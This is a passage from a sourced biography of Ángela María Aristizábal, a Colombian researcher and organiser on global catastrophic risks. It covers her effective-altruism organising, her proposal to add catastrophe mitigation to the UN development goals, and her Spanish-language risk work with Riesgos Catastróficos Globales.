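# Ángela María Aristizábal: a professional biography

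## Who is Ángela María Aristizábal, and how did she come to work on catastrophic risks?

Ángela María Aristizábal is a Colombian researcher and programme organiser who works on global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. She organised for the effective altruism (EA) movement in Colombia, and by late 2022 she was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a now-closed Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. She also ran a programme for young professionals in the Spanish-speaking EA community. She later set up a fellowship on AI risk at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended funding for the fellowship.

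In a 2008 book, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković understood global catastrophic risks as risks of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, according to the summary in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Pérez, 2021). Existential risks are the most extreme kind, threatening human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually rank existential risks high because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Effective altruism is the wider movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. They commonly compare problems by scale (how much harm a problem does), neglectedness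 (how few people already work on it) and tractability (how far extra work would help). Some of them fund malaria nets, and others study pandemics or AI.

No reliable source found so far covers Aristizábal's degrees, universities, early jobs or any training in foresight. The earliest dated source is *Geographic diversity in EA*, her first post on the EA Forum, published on 15 June 2020. The Forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, and she writes there as AmAristizabal. In the post, she described herself as young and on a low salary, and said she was saving to donate later. She wanted to work on improving institutional decision-making, which in EA means helping governments and other large bodies reason and choose better.

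### Organising in Colombia

The clearest account of Aristizábal's work in Colombia comes from Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch and a fellow organiser. In *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, Sevilla (2022) wrote that she "had been doing community building in Colombia" before mentioning her programme for young professionals. Community building is the movement's term for starting and supporting local groups and introducing newcomers to its ideas. Sevilla gave no dates for this work and named no group that she founded. He credited the university groups in Bogotá and Santiago largely to four other people, and by the time he wrote, Jaime Andrés Fernández was leading the Colombian community. Sevilla called himself biased and thanked Aristizábal for comments on his draft. His praise should be discounted somewhat, but he is a good source for the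 basic fact that she organised in Colombia, because he was an insider and she had read his text.

In June 2020, a Brazilian commenter on the forum, Ramiro, suggested a network to connect South American effective altruists, and Aristizábal accepted the same day. She also brought the subject of her post to an online EA "Unconference". In December 2021, a forum reader asked her which Colombian charities were most effective. She replied that nobody had a very good answer yet, passed on the name of a man who was starting a charity evaluator in Colombia, and invited the reader to write to her about new projects in the country or join the Spanish-speaking community's online workspace.

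The 2020 discussion contains one early sign of Aristizábal's interest in catastrophic risks, but no decision to work on them. The day after her post appeared, she wrote that debates on AI safety needed more views from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), since access to AI was unequal between and within countries and the technology was already deepening inequality in some of them. Most of the discussion concerned a choice that anyone in her position would have to make before taking up a global problem.

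### The case for working close to home

In her post, Aristizábal listed questions that she suspected the movement had not considered enough because so few of its members came from countries like hers. She held no strong position on most of them, but nearly all lean towards local action.

She first wondered whether Colombians' donations might do more at home, because giving to a charity abroad meant buying dollars with a weak and volatile currency. She then considered how the effective altruism movement measures need. Colombia's national income is higher than that of many countries to which effective altruists send donations, but national averages don't show that some of its regions are extremely poor, even compared with the richer cities of poorer countries. She also suspected that policy careers mattered even more in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, because institutions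 in low- and middle-income countries had more room to improve.

Her example of women in government challenges the effective altruism movement's method. Effective altruists tend to pass over gender equality because they think it already gets plenty of attention. She wrote that this may be true in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where a government that barely includes women, half of the population, has a more basic problem than cognitive bias in its decisions.

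She also made an argument based on what motivates people to give. She could not persuade a friend's uncle to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, but she could persuade him to support a Colombian charity. She was not fond of nationalism, and she granted that there might be no rational argument for valuing a life in Colombia above one in sub-Saharan Africa. Her argument can hold even if the Colombian charity achieves less with each peso, as long as the uncle would otherwise give nothing. It does not support the separate claim that someone already willing to give anywhere should give locally.

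The replies weakened some of this and supported the rest. Ramiro argued that the exchange-rate argument works only for a donor whose currency has fallen further than the recipient's. If a donor's currency falls from two to the dollar to four, the donation seems to lose half its value. But if the dollar has risen against every currency, as Ramiro thought it might in the pandemic, the recipient's currency has fallen too, and the loss roughly cancels out. Ramiro had also found that Brazilians were often more suspicious of local charities than of well-known foreign ones. People liked the idea of GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households, but when they considered a Brazilian equivalent, they asked how anyone could know that recipients would not spend the money on drink. This evidence is anecdotal, but it conflicts with the story of the uncle.

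Vaidehi Agarwalla agreed with the point about regions, noting that some of the poorest Indian states have populations and poverty levels comparable to those of the poorest African countries. Agarwalla proposed studying one's own country systematically by working out where it has an advantage, interviewing experts, and reading what development researchers have already written. Agarwalla also warned that the only person with an EA outlook in a government office might burn out.

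This prompted Aristizábal to ask, on 18 June 2020, whether people from poorer countries who want to do the most good should take up global problems or look for the most important, neglected and tractable ones in their own country or region. She gave the example of a Brazilian who wants to improve institutions. Reforming Brazil's executive branch would be easier for this person than gaining any influence over American institutions, even though American politics affects more people. Brian Tan, a co-founder of EA Philippines, answered that national research would help the movement find better priorities worldwide, and that people could achieve more by using their advantages in their own regions. He advised listing global problems beside local ones and looking for local jobs that addressed either.

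Such jobs were scarce, at least on the movement's own lists. Two months later a commenter counted the "biggest impact" posts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to effective altruists, and found 15 in LMICs against 336 in rich countries. The count shows what a reader in Bogotá would have found there, but one English-language board is a poor measure of useful work, and the numbers probably reflect where the employers known to its editors were based. Another commenter, clairey, added the less visible difficulties of distance: few like-minded people nearby, families who do not regard charity as a career, and the expense of visiting London or San Francisco.

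Advice was scarce too. Ramiro had found nothing from 80,000 Hours on public policy that suited someone entering the Brazilian civil service. In an undated post for readers in poorer countries, *What if you want to have a big social impact...*, its advisers wrote that they felt uncomfortable as authorities on the subject, because they didn't know their readers' circumstances and because bad advice would do more damage to people in precarious positions. They gave general advice instead: study, network, learn English, and get a degree.

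### The career guide of 2022

On 15 December 2022, Aristizábal and three co-authors, Surbhi B, Mo Putera and the forum user varun_agr, published a fuller answer on the EA Forum, a career guide for people in low- and middle-income countries. The four came from India, Malaysia and Colombia. They presented the guide as the tentative result of their discussions and reported "internal disagreements about the best paths to greater impact". They did not record who took which side, so no recommendation can be credited to Aristizábal alone.

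Their default advice to newcomers is to build career capital, meaning skills, credentials, connections and resources, before attempting anything ambitious. They argue that people in most fields are most productive between 40 and 50, so skills acquired early stay useful for a long time, including outside the movement. Newcomers who start projects hastily may do harm, or miss better opportunities that a little more training would have brought. They put fluent English near the top of the list because the movement makes its most important decisions in that language. They concede that many people in LMICs cannot afford years of preparation. They suggest that these people take a salaried job in a related field and study on the side, and they call on funders to make up the shortfall.

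On the question from 2020, the guide advises readers to prepare to work on global problems unless they have very clear reasons to choose a local cause. It argues that there are many countries, so nobody should expect the world's most important problem or its most effective charity to be in their own, particularly if that country is not among the poorest, and that serious problems cross borders anyway. The guide also argues that people from LMICs bring something that global organisations lack. It says that white men from rich countries dominate the main EA institutions, which probably leads to worse choices about what to fund and how to carry it out, and that having more people from LMICs in senior posts would change how the movement spends its money everywhere.

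The authors allow broad exceptions. Someone with unusual local knowledge, experience or contacts may do more good at home, as may a citizen of India, China or Brazil, where work on a national problem can reach hundreds of millions of people. The authors single out policy jobs in low- and middle-income countries as a promising local path, which preserves the main point of Aristizábal's Brazilian example. Some global problems, such as pandemic preparedness and food security, also need people who can coordinate a response inside each country. For these problems, the authors want people to choose the global problem first and then ask what their own country is well placed to contribute.

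They are most discouraging about evaluating local charities, although they say the best local charity is one of the two things newcomers ask them about most. Few local charities analyse their cost-effectiveness or even collect the data to do so, and most are reluctant to share results and accounts. Published estimates mislead in many ways, and the better a figure looks, the more a reader should doubt it. The authors think new groups are unlikely to find charities that match those already recommended by GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, especially in middle-income countries. Improving a mediocre charity does not solve this problem, because if one kind of programme does ten times as much good per dollar as another, better management will hardly ever close the gap.

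They still think evaluation can be useful for redirecting money that would stay in the country anyway, especially where the law restricts donations abroad, and for teaching beginners to think about costs and results. They recommend a shortcut from EA Philippines, whose members took charities that international evaluators already rated highly, checked which of them worked in the Philippines, and adapted the existing calculations. By their estimate, the vitamin A programme that the charity Vitamin Angels runs there is about 3.8 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. For wider research into national priorities, they share criteria from Yi-Yang Chua, a Malaysian organiser, who says a group should have, among other things, more than 100 hours of research time to spend over more than six months and a record of finishing projects of that length.

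The guide supports its advice with argument and includes no comparison of actual careers. Its rule of thumb also leaves open a question Aristizábal had raised. The advice to look abroad is strongest for people outside the poorest countries, and the advice to research local priorities is strongest for those in large, low-income ones. Both sort people by national income, a measure she had criticised in 2020 for hiding Colombia's poorest regions. When a reader called that a huge oversight in December 2021, she answered that she would like to see more research on it, but the guide, which came out a year later, contains none.

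The guide is similarly cautious about community building, which Aristizábal had done in Colombia. According to the guide, community building can multiply one person's effect by drawing in others, but its value depends on how much direct work, such as saving lives, those others go on to do. Many people who are not suited to it also take it up, since anyone can start a reading group. One reader of the guide added a reason to work on global problems first. This reader had noticed that in several thriving communities outside the usual centres, a few people from the country had gone into direct work and then advised those who were setting up groups at home. Aristizábal was by then doing something similar. Eight days before the guide appeared, Sevilla had described her as a researcher at FHI who was also mentoring members of the Spanish-speaking community.

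## What did she do at the Future of Humanity Institute?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. According to its website, FHI's researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and helped develop the ideas of existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism. It had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), a long-serving researcher there, blames the faculty's bureaucracy but concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

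At FHI, Aristizábal worked on global catastrophic risks and community building. The only dated evidence of her position is the forum post of 7 December 2022 in which Sevilla called her a "researcher at FHI". No source found so far gives her programme or starting date. She may have been in the Research Scholars Programme, which FHI launched in 2018 to give promising young researchers two years at the institute, but nothing found so far connects her with it. The hiring freeze makes her arrival harder to date, because she could have come before it took full effect or by a route it left open. The institute's website is little help for those years because, as Sandberg records, FHI lost the ability to update it in 2022.

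### The proposal for an eighteenth goal

*GCRs mitigation* is her longest known text, which she published on the EA Forum on 8 June 2021. In the subtitle she calls the mitigation of global catastrophic risks (GCRs) "the missing Sustainable Development Goal". UN member states adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, to be met by 2030, on subjects such as poverty, health, education and climate. Aristizábal wanted to know whether longtermists should press for more attention to catastrophic risks in whatever agenda follows.

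She wrote the post over two weeks and said its views were neither strongly held nor stable. She was looking for collaborators and for advice on whether to continue. She named no employer, and no source found so far shows that she was at FHI by that date, so the post should not count as FHI research. But she already knew people from the institute. She thanked Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti for comments, and CJLPA's contributors' page, *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, describes both as research scholars at FHI. She also thanked Elise Bohan, whose book on transhumanism Sandberg lists among the institute's popular science.

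Aristizábal chose catastrophic risks over existential ones for two main reasons. First, she thought governments would more readily take up risks that seemed urgent and familiar, and might move on to existential risks later. Second, she could argue from premises that development experts already held. Someone who wants to end poverty does not need to care about humanity's potential over millions of years to see that a global catastrophe would make poverty worse. She added that the same reasoning covers any foreseeable "tail risk" (an unlikely but very severe event) large enough to affect development indicators.

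### What the goals already covered

Aristizábal went through all 17 goals looking for targets that might reduce global risks. She called her selection very rough, since her only test was whether something looked like a risk-mitigation strategy. She found at least one candidate under every goal except education, gender equality, industry and innovation, and international partnerships. Many candidates concerned disasters or the environment, such as building resilience to climate-related disasters, reducing ocean acidification and managing chemical waste.

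She acknowledged that some entries fitted poorly. Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, has indicators for homicide, bribery and violence against children, none of which is a global catastrophe. She kept them because researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk treat some forms of injustice as drivers of global risk, but she was unsure which forms matter. She included the protection of cultural heritage because it shows people what they would lose in a catastrophe, although it does not defend against one.

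Her main finding was that risk reduction in the goals focuses mostly on climate change and other environmental threats, while neglecting engineered pandemics and AI. The environmental targets are also more precise. She traced this to the history of sustainability, an idea that goes back to Saxon forestry around 1700, when mining had used up whole forests. The modern version came from a UN commission in 1987 that tried to reconcile economic growth with ecological damage. People could also see environmental harm early, and extreme weather served as a warning. She took some encouragement from how environmentalists had turned a distant and uncertain problem into laws, research budgets and yearly statistics, and she thought people working on other risks could learn from them.

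### COVID-19 and the precondition argument

The post's main claim is that reducing catastrophic risks is a precondition of the other goals and so does not compete with them. Aristizábal used COVID-19 as an example. The third goal, on health, had 13 targets and 28 indicators, many of them standard measures such as child and maternal mortality. One target, 3.D, is for countries to improve their early warning systems for global health risks. She argued that too little progress on 3.D left the world vulnerable to a pandemic that then set back nearly all the other goals and targets.

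The figures she cited were estimates from early in the pandemic. COVID-19 was expected to push 71 million more people into extreme poverty, the first rise in global poverty in decades. By April 2020, school closures had kept close to 1.6 billion children and young people out of class. The pandemic had also interrupted immunisation in around 70 countries and threatened food supplies. She concluded from this that a philanthropist who cared only about education might have done more for it by funding pandemic preparedness than by funding schools.

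She also criticised the UN's response. On its website, the UN gave the effects of COVID-19 as a reason to care about each goal. For example, it said ending poverty mattered because the pandemic would make millions poor. She thought this was backwards, since the same figures were a reason to prevent pandemics.

Her point about the education donor depends on how much preparedness spending lowers the chance of a pandemic, which she did not estimate. Suppose a pandemic would destroy an amount of schooling L, and a given sum spent on preparedness lowers the chance of one by Δp. That sum does more for education than spending it on schools if Δp × L is greater than the schooling it would have bought directly. If 1.6 billion pupils each lost half a year, L would be 800 million pupil-years, and lowering the chance by one percentage point would save 8 million of them on average. COVID-19 showed that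 L can be enormous, but not how much a better warning system would have lowered the chance, and a warning helps only if governments act on it. The same spending also protects health, income and food, which supports her case, so a fair comparison would add up the benefits under every goal.

Even if preparedness wins that comparison, the UN may not need a separate goal for it. In the case of COVID-19, a suitable target, 3.D, already existed, and by Aristizábal's own account the problem was its low priority. Governments could neglect an eighteenth goal just as easily. More money and better indicators for 3.D would be a more direct remedy. The case for something new is stronger for engineered pandemics and AI, which she found the agenda neglected, but the UN could add targets for them under the existing goals on health and institutions. The other goals also depend on more than catastrophic risks.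 She noted herself that a healthier and better educated population would cope better with disasters, which makes clinics and schools preconditions too.

The better argument for a separate goal is that it would be conspicuous. Climate change, the risk she found best covered, has its own goal as well as related targets elsewhere. This is weak evidence, since environmentalists had been campaigning for decades before the UN wrote the goals, and the climate goal may be more a result of that attention than a cause of it. One of the next steps Aristizábal listed was to find out whether the SDGs change what countries do or only record where they were already heading. She guessed that they do both. She calls for a separate goal in her subtitle, but in the text she asks only for "a bigger focus" on catastrophic risks in the next agenda.

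The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has since favoured building risk reduction into existing development work. Its 2023 policy brief said that decision-makers do not usually count the long-term costs of investing too little in disaster risk reduction (UNDRR, 2023). It called for systematic assessments of medium- and long-term disaster risk in all public and private investment, including choices that might create new risks later. It also said that fully integrating disaster work into the UN's framework for cooperating with countries on sustainable development was a challenge. The brief deals with disasters generally, so it supports Aristizábal's complaint about short-sighted planning more than her concern with engineered pandemics or AI.

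### Safety as a resource

Aristizábal's second argument starts from the UN's definition of sustainable development, which is meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Because this definition isn't limited to the environment, she argued, any threat to future generations should count as a sustainability issue. She suggested that the UN plans in 15-year periods only because longer ones are politically and psychologically harder to handle.

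She then borrowed an idea from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. Ord describes the existential risk that humanity accumulates over its whole future as a budget, which he calls "the ultimate nonrenewable resource". A risk that seems tolerable for one century is ruinous if it continues. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were one in ten each century, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. At one in a hundred, it would be about 90 per cent.

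Aristizábal connected this to a debate in environmental economics. Under "weak" sustainability, a country may use up natural capital, such as forests and reefs, as long as it builds enough human capital to compensate. Under "strong" sustainability, one cannot replace the other. She proposed safety as a third quantity, which people cannot keep trading for the other two at the present rate. In her view, the world was using up both nature and safety faster than it could sustain.

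The two arguments support different conclusions. Ord's budget concerns existential risks, where a single loss is permanent. COVID-19 was a catastrophe the world could recover from, and Aristizábal had left existential risks aside to make her proposal easier to accept. The budget argument therefore applies to only part of what her goal would cover, unless lesser catastrophes also make existential ones more likely. It also requires development experts to care about the very long term, which the precondition argument was meant to avoid.

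She used one of Bostrom's diagrams to place the SDGs within a longer plan. It shows humanity as a rocket moving through safe and deadly regions of a space whose three dimensions are technology, coordination and insight. Aristizábal guessed that a world that met all 17 goals would have much better coordination and slightly more technology and insight. She was unsure about technology, because goals that protect natural resources might slow it down, and she doubted that the added insight would be of the kind that prevents existential catastrophe. Humanity would avoid exhausting the planet's resources, which the diagram represents as the rocket running out of fuel, but it would still be heading for the dangers from new technologies. She thought the SDGs aim at what Bostrom and Ord call a sustainable state, in which humanity could remain for a while, rather than a sustainable trajectory, which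 keeps the total risk low.

### Objections and replies

Aristizábal listed several objections to her own proposal. The SDGs are not binding, and a new set would start only after 2030. Some risks may be too urgent to wait that long and too dangerous to leave to voluntary promises. One framework may not suit all the risks, since AI safety and biological weapons call for quite different measures. Other bodies, such as the G20, the OECD or local governments, might handle some of them better. Governments might also do better to treat certain man-made risks as crimes, although she pointed out that the SDGs already include the prevention of some crimes.

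Other objections concerned the people she hoped to bring together. Some critics see the SDGs as a "Eurocentric" plan imposed from above. Disarmament advocates already struggle to get attention within the SDGs, and AI would probably struggle more, since nuclear weapons are at least a familiar subject at the UN. She wondered whether development workers regard security as a narrow or right-wing concern that treats symptoms rather than causes. Values might also conflict, since people worried about catastrophe might give up more present welfare for safety than people working on poverty would accept.

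In favour of a new goal, she argued that it could draw on the programmes governments, companies and schools already had for meeting the existing goals. Countries that fell behind would face public embarrassment, which can work without legal force. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations was a precedent. COVID-19 had also made officials more willing to listen, so she thought acting soon might have an unusually large effect. She cited a Simon Institute paper that urged policymakers to spend the 2020s preparing an agenda for the period after 2030.

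Her reasons in favour show that the SDGs attract attention with little effort, which suits a problem whose main obstacle is neglect. Her objection that the goals are not binding is hardest to answer for engineered pathogens and AI, where one country or laboratory that ignores a voluntary goal could put everyone at risk. For those two, a goal could at most prepare the way for a treaty or a law. One of her suggestions would help with the short time frame. The UN could set a distant aim, work out what countries would need to achieve by 2045 to be on course for it, and base the 15-year targets on that.

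Readers were mostly friendly and did not press her on these points. Ramiro, the Brazilian who had answered her first post, was persuaded. He argued that attention is scarce and that companies and governments look to the SDGs when they want to signal virtue. He also pointed out that the goals omit animal welfare. Aristizábal replied that the goals might have spread widely because businesses and charities had helped to draft them, and that someone should find out how much of their influence was merely symbolic.

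Another reader, fmoreno, wanted her to add information hazards (the harm that true information can do when it spreads) to the objections, and she agreed. Fmoreno also observed that violence is a serious problem in Latin America, where both came from, and called the rule of law the most basic precondition of social development, which applied her own argument to a different problem. She responded by asking why effective altruists focus so much on violence in their long-term work, through war and nuclear weapons, and so little in their work on present-day poverty, but did not discuss the parallel with her argument. She guessed that the reason was that the effects of violence prevention are harder to measure than those of health programmes.

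In September 2022 a reader, Eyad Mohamed Ali, reported using the post in a discussion with a group focused on the SDGs, some of whom then became interested in effective altruism. This single anecdote concerns recruitment more than policy, but it suggests that her framing could reach the audience she had in mind.

Ramírez Sáenz, a politics student in Bogotá, also refers to the proposal in an undated essay, *Catástrofes existenciales y continuación fallida dentro del modelo de las 3 capas*. He calls it "ODS 18", the Spanish for SDG 18, and cites an article that Aristizábal published in September 2021 on the website of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking network of experts on these risks. The essay examines a model by Sandberg and two other researchers that sorts defences against extinction into prevention, response and resilience. Ramírez Sáenz objects that the model protects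 the human species but overlooks disasters in which people survive and civilisation does not, and he wants proposals such as Aristizábal's to distinguish between extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Her choice of catastrophic over existential risks already meets part of this concern, because a goal defined by global harm would cover the collapse of civilisation whether or not anyone survived.

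## What was her part in building catastrophic-risk work in Spanish?

Aristizábal was one of three people who started the first project of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), the network that published her September 2021 article. The other two were Sevilla, then affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Juan García of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. No source found so far calls her a co-founder of RCG itself.

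### Was she a co-founder?

The best evidence for a founding role is Sevilla (2021), *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain*. He wrote on 1 December 2021 that the three of them had planned and begun the project over the previous few months. They wanted to publish authoritative Spanish-language material on catastrophic risks and to help the Spanish government find and fix gaps in its risk management. He listed RCG's website among their joint results.

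Other evidence suggests a smaller role. Sevilla, García, Laura González and Jaime Andrés Fernández designed the website, and Aristizábal joined its network of experts along with two other researchers. The forum's list of posts, *Effective altruism in Spanish*, dates the launch to 14 September 2021. In July 2022 Sevilla included her in the RCG team, but in December he called only himself and García co-founders. RCG hired a professional team in early 2023. The announcement, *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues, 2023), lists Sevilla and García as the board of directors and Aristizábal, by then at ITAM, as one of several expert advisers.

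These accounts are compatible if three people started a project and two of them took charge of the organisation that grew out of it. Sevilla's December 2022 post is weak evidence against her being a co-founder, because he gave each person about a line and may have chosen her Oxford job as the most notable thing about her. But she had commented on his draft, and the make-up of the board also suggests she was not a co-founder. The evidence supports calling her a co-initiator of RCG's Spanish project and an early member of its team, but not a co-founder of RCG.

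### The Spanish project

The three chose Spain because they all spoke Spanish, two of them were Spanish and one lived there. They also thought the field neglected countries other than Britain and the United States. They hoped to expand into Latin America later.

In an undated guide for people who want to improve public institutions from outside, García, Sevilla and Aristizabal described how they approached Spanish public bodies. They checked the organisation chart of every Spanish government department, listed 66 public bodies that dealt with risk, and cut the list to six. Then they asked for interviews, explaining that they were writing an article about risk management. Some bodies didn't answer at first, but one did, and the three used that contact to reach others. They thought it might have helped that one of them had ties to Cambridge. Before proposing any changes, they wanted to learn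 from the interviews how officials chose their priorities.

The main result was *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España*, a November 2021 report by Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal. Aristizábal signed it as a member of FHI, so she was at the institute by then, more than a year before Sevilla's December 2022 post. The report covers Spain's National Civil Protection System, which coordinates the response to emergencies. She and her two co-authors interviewed officials at two national bodies (the civil protection directorate and the army's emergency unit), the regional services of Madrid and Andalusia, and the city services of Madrid and Seville. No source found so far shows how they divided the work, so none of the interviews or findings can be credited to her alone.

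The system's strength is that it responds flexibly. In an emergency, the responsible body brings together the relevant specialists, such as firefighters for a forest fire or doctors and funeral directors for a pandemic, and they meet regularly until it is over. Every municipality with more than 20,000 people must have its own civil protection team and emergency plans.

The authors found foresight much weaker. Spanish law lists the risks that need special plans, and they could not work out how legislators had chosen them. The list combines common dangers such as forest fires and floods with nuclear accidents, which have a long history of regulation, and tsunamis, which last struck Spain centuries ago. Adding a risk would require changing the law. Regional and city services may plan for other risks, but few officials were trying to foresee any. The head of civil protection in Seville told them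 that officials had historically drawn up emergency plans only after a catastrophe. A lieutenant colonel in the emergency unit said that without extra resources, any new priority would displace an existing one.

Officials knew about rare disasters. The national director mentioned a solar storm that could knock out the electricity grid, and his staff were studying chains of emergencies like the one at Fukushima, where a tsunami led to a nuclear accident. But they relied on general plans to deal with whatever happened. When a forum reader asked how open officials were to planning for global catastrophes, Sevilla replied that he thought they valued resilience but had "no patience for hypotheticals" and would not consider plans for specific catastrophes.

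Sevilla also thought that civil protection had responded well to COVID-19 once the government declared a state of alarm, but had done practically nothing before that. This fits Aristizábal's argument about the SDGs, that governments had paid too little attention to early warning. But it only partly tests her argument, because epidemic warnings were the job of a health ministry centre that the three had been unable to interview.

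Sevilla, García and Aristizábal cautioned in an English summary, *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (2021), that they were not experts in law or civil protection and that some of their conclusions were personal impressions. One such impression, that civil servants were very open to collaboration, is probably too favourable, because the three could judge only the officials who had agreed to see them.

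The clearest practical result was an invitation from Madrid City Hall to help update its emergency plan. The three also planned a workshop where officials would discuss a regular assessment of new risks and a plan for food supply disruptions. A year later, Sevilla (2022) reported in *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* that RCG had signed an agreement with the city. No source found so far shows whether the workshop took place or whether Madrid changed its plan as a result.

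### Writing about catastrophe in Spanish

Aristizábal also wrote for RCG's website. Ramírez Sáenz, the politics student who discussed her proposal for an eighteenth development goal, lists two of her articles in his bibliography. *Desarrollo sostenible y mitigación de riesgos* ("Sustainable development and risk mitigation") appeared on 21 September 2021, a week after the site opened. *Definiciones: Riesgos y catástrofes globales y existenciales* ("Definitions: global and existential risks and catastrophes") followed on 26 March 2022.

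Ramírez Sáenz cites the second article for the idea of a "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but civilisation collapses beyond recovery or becomes a permanent dystopia. Ord makes the same distinction in *The Precipice*, so Aristizábal's article was introducing an existing idea to Spanish readers. Ramírez Sáenz bases his criticism of the model that Sandberg helped to design on this idea. He points out that the Nazis wanted to remake the social order so that only they had a future, which would have been a catastrophe but not the end of the species. He also sees a political difficulty, since some anarchists might welcome a collapse of organised states that others would call a failure.

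His essay won first prize in a contest that RCG ran from 4 March to 30 May 2022. The organisers wanted to encourage people to study catastrophic risks and write about them in Spanish. Their call for entries, *Concurso de ensayos sobre Riesgos Catastróficos Globales en Español*, offered prizes of up to €1,000. Sevilla led the judging. He thanked Aristizábal, along with the rest of the team and many others, for support and help with promotion, and no source found so far shows that she had a larger role. Her definitions article came out while the contest was open. Entrants had reason to read the organisers' website, so one citation in a winning essay is weak evidence of how widely people read her.

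*Results of a Spanish-speaking essay contest about Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sevilla, 2022) reports that RCG had expected about twenty entries and received 141 valid ones. The website had about 39,000 visits over the three months, compared with fewer than 200 in January and February. Nearly nine in ten visits came from seven countries where effective altruism had hardly any presence, led by the Dominican Republic and Guatemala. About 4 per cent came from Colombia and less than 1 per cent from Spain.

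The quality was much lower. The judges discarded 103 entries as off-topic, badly argued, nearly empty or spam, and considered only 11 good enough to be finalists. Climate and the environment drew 31 entries, while only seven were about biological risks and five about AI. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, covered the contest's cost of about $10,000. Sevilla put this at roughly $70 per essay and judged it good value, but it comes to about $900 per finalist. He acknowledged that the contest had proved it could attract attention, but not yet that it could find talent.

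Aristizábal commented on Spanish-language writing in a forum post under the username AmAristizabal. She was apparently replying to Simon Ruiz-Martinez, who had published a case for writing in Spanish in January 2023 and was starting an initiative at UPB, a university. She wrote that, in her experience, there was considerable demand for material in Spanish, and even short, simple articles could fill an important gap. She suggested workshops where Spanish-speaking writers could practise producing original work, which could be tried at universities such as UPB.

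She also warned that if Spanish speakers wrote without enough contact with the English-speaking movement, two separate communities could form, one with far more money and decision-making power. She advised new writers to read widely in English and absorb the movement's norms of communication, but also to criticise those norms and bring new ones back to English speakers. She thought multilingual options on the forum might help. The career guide she co-wrote in 2022 recommends fluent English for a similar reason.

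The contest offers some support for both parts of her view. Thousands of people visited a Spanish website on an obscure subject, but prize money and publicity drew them there, so the figures don't show how many would have come for the articles alone. The large number of weak entries suggests that workshops would be useful. Sevilla's judging also suggests that the movement may find it hard to take in ideas from Spanish-speaking writers. About four entrants argued that the world was already in a collapse caused by capitalism. Sevilla found this too simple, but conceded that he might be dismissing it only because it was unfamiliar. A writer who had already absorbed the movement's norms might not have submitted such an essay.

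### The fellows programme

Aristizábal also organised a fellows programme to develop young professionals in the Spanish-speaking community. The only account found so far is a short passage by Sevilla in December 2022. He wrote that the fellows had gone on to take part in the United Nations, lead local effective altruism groups and "do other amazing projects". He gave no dates, numbers, names or course content, and did not say whether fellows received money. The programme probably included mentoring, since he described her as a mentor.

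In the same post, Sevilla described two women who led the movement's work in Mexico and were also involved with the UN. He did not say that they had been her fellows. Even if every fellow did well, the programme may have contributed little to their success, because people selected for their promise often succeed anyway. Sevilla admitted his bias, and he was also her collaborator at RCG.

He credited most of the community's growth to other people. From the summer of 2021, Sandra Malagón and Laura González worked on it professionally with a grant. By his count, they had run about 40 groups of an online introductory course, reaching some 150 people, and two camps for about 80 more. Malagón also started a separate community fellowship in Mexico City. Aristizábal contributed a programme for people further along, within an effort that Malagón and González led.

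### RCG after 2023

When RCG presented its new team in March 2023, it had enough money for three months; Sevilla had been looking for $733,000 to cover the year. The team planned to work on AI regulation in Spain, epidemic detection in Latin America, and food supplies in a nuclear winter, when soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. By August RCG's main fundraising efforts had failed, and private donors were keeping it open. By December it was using the name Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). That month, in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) dated its beginning to February of that year, which leaves out the Spanish project. Their recap lists four research reports and a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for Argentina's national disaster plan. Aristizábal did not sign it, and no source found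 so far gives her a role in the organisation after March 2023.

AI then became ORCG's best-funded subject. In 2024, it helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with money from Longview Philanthropy, and won a grant from Open Philanthropy for its AI Risk Explorer project. It also published a report on using European public supercomputers for AI safety research and other broadly beneficial work. Its AI projects had funding through 2025, but its work on pandemics, food and general risk management did not have enough. On 30 April 2025, staff including Tinoco and Ulloa published an "emergency call" for support. No later source found so far shows how much they raised or whether ORCG still operates at the same scale.

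## What did she set up in Mexico City, and what does she do now?

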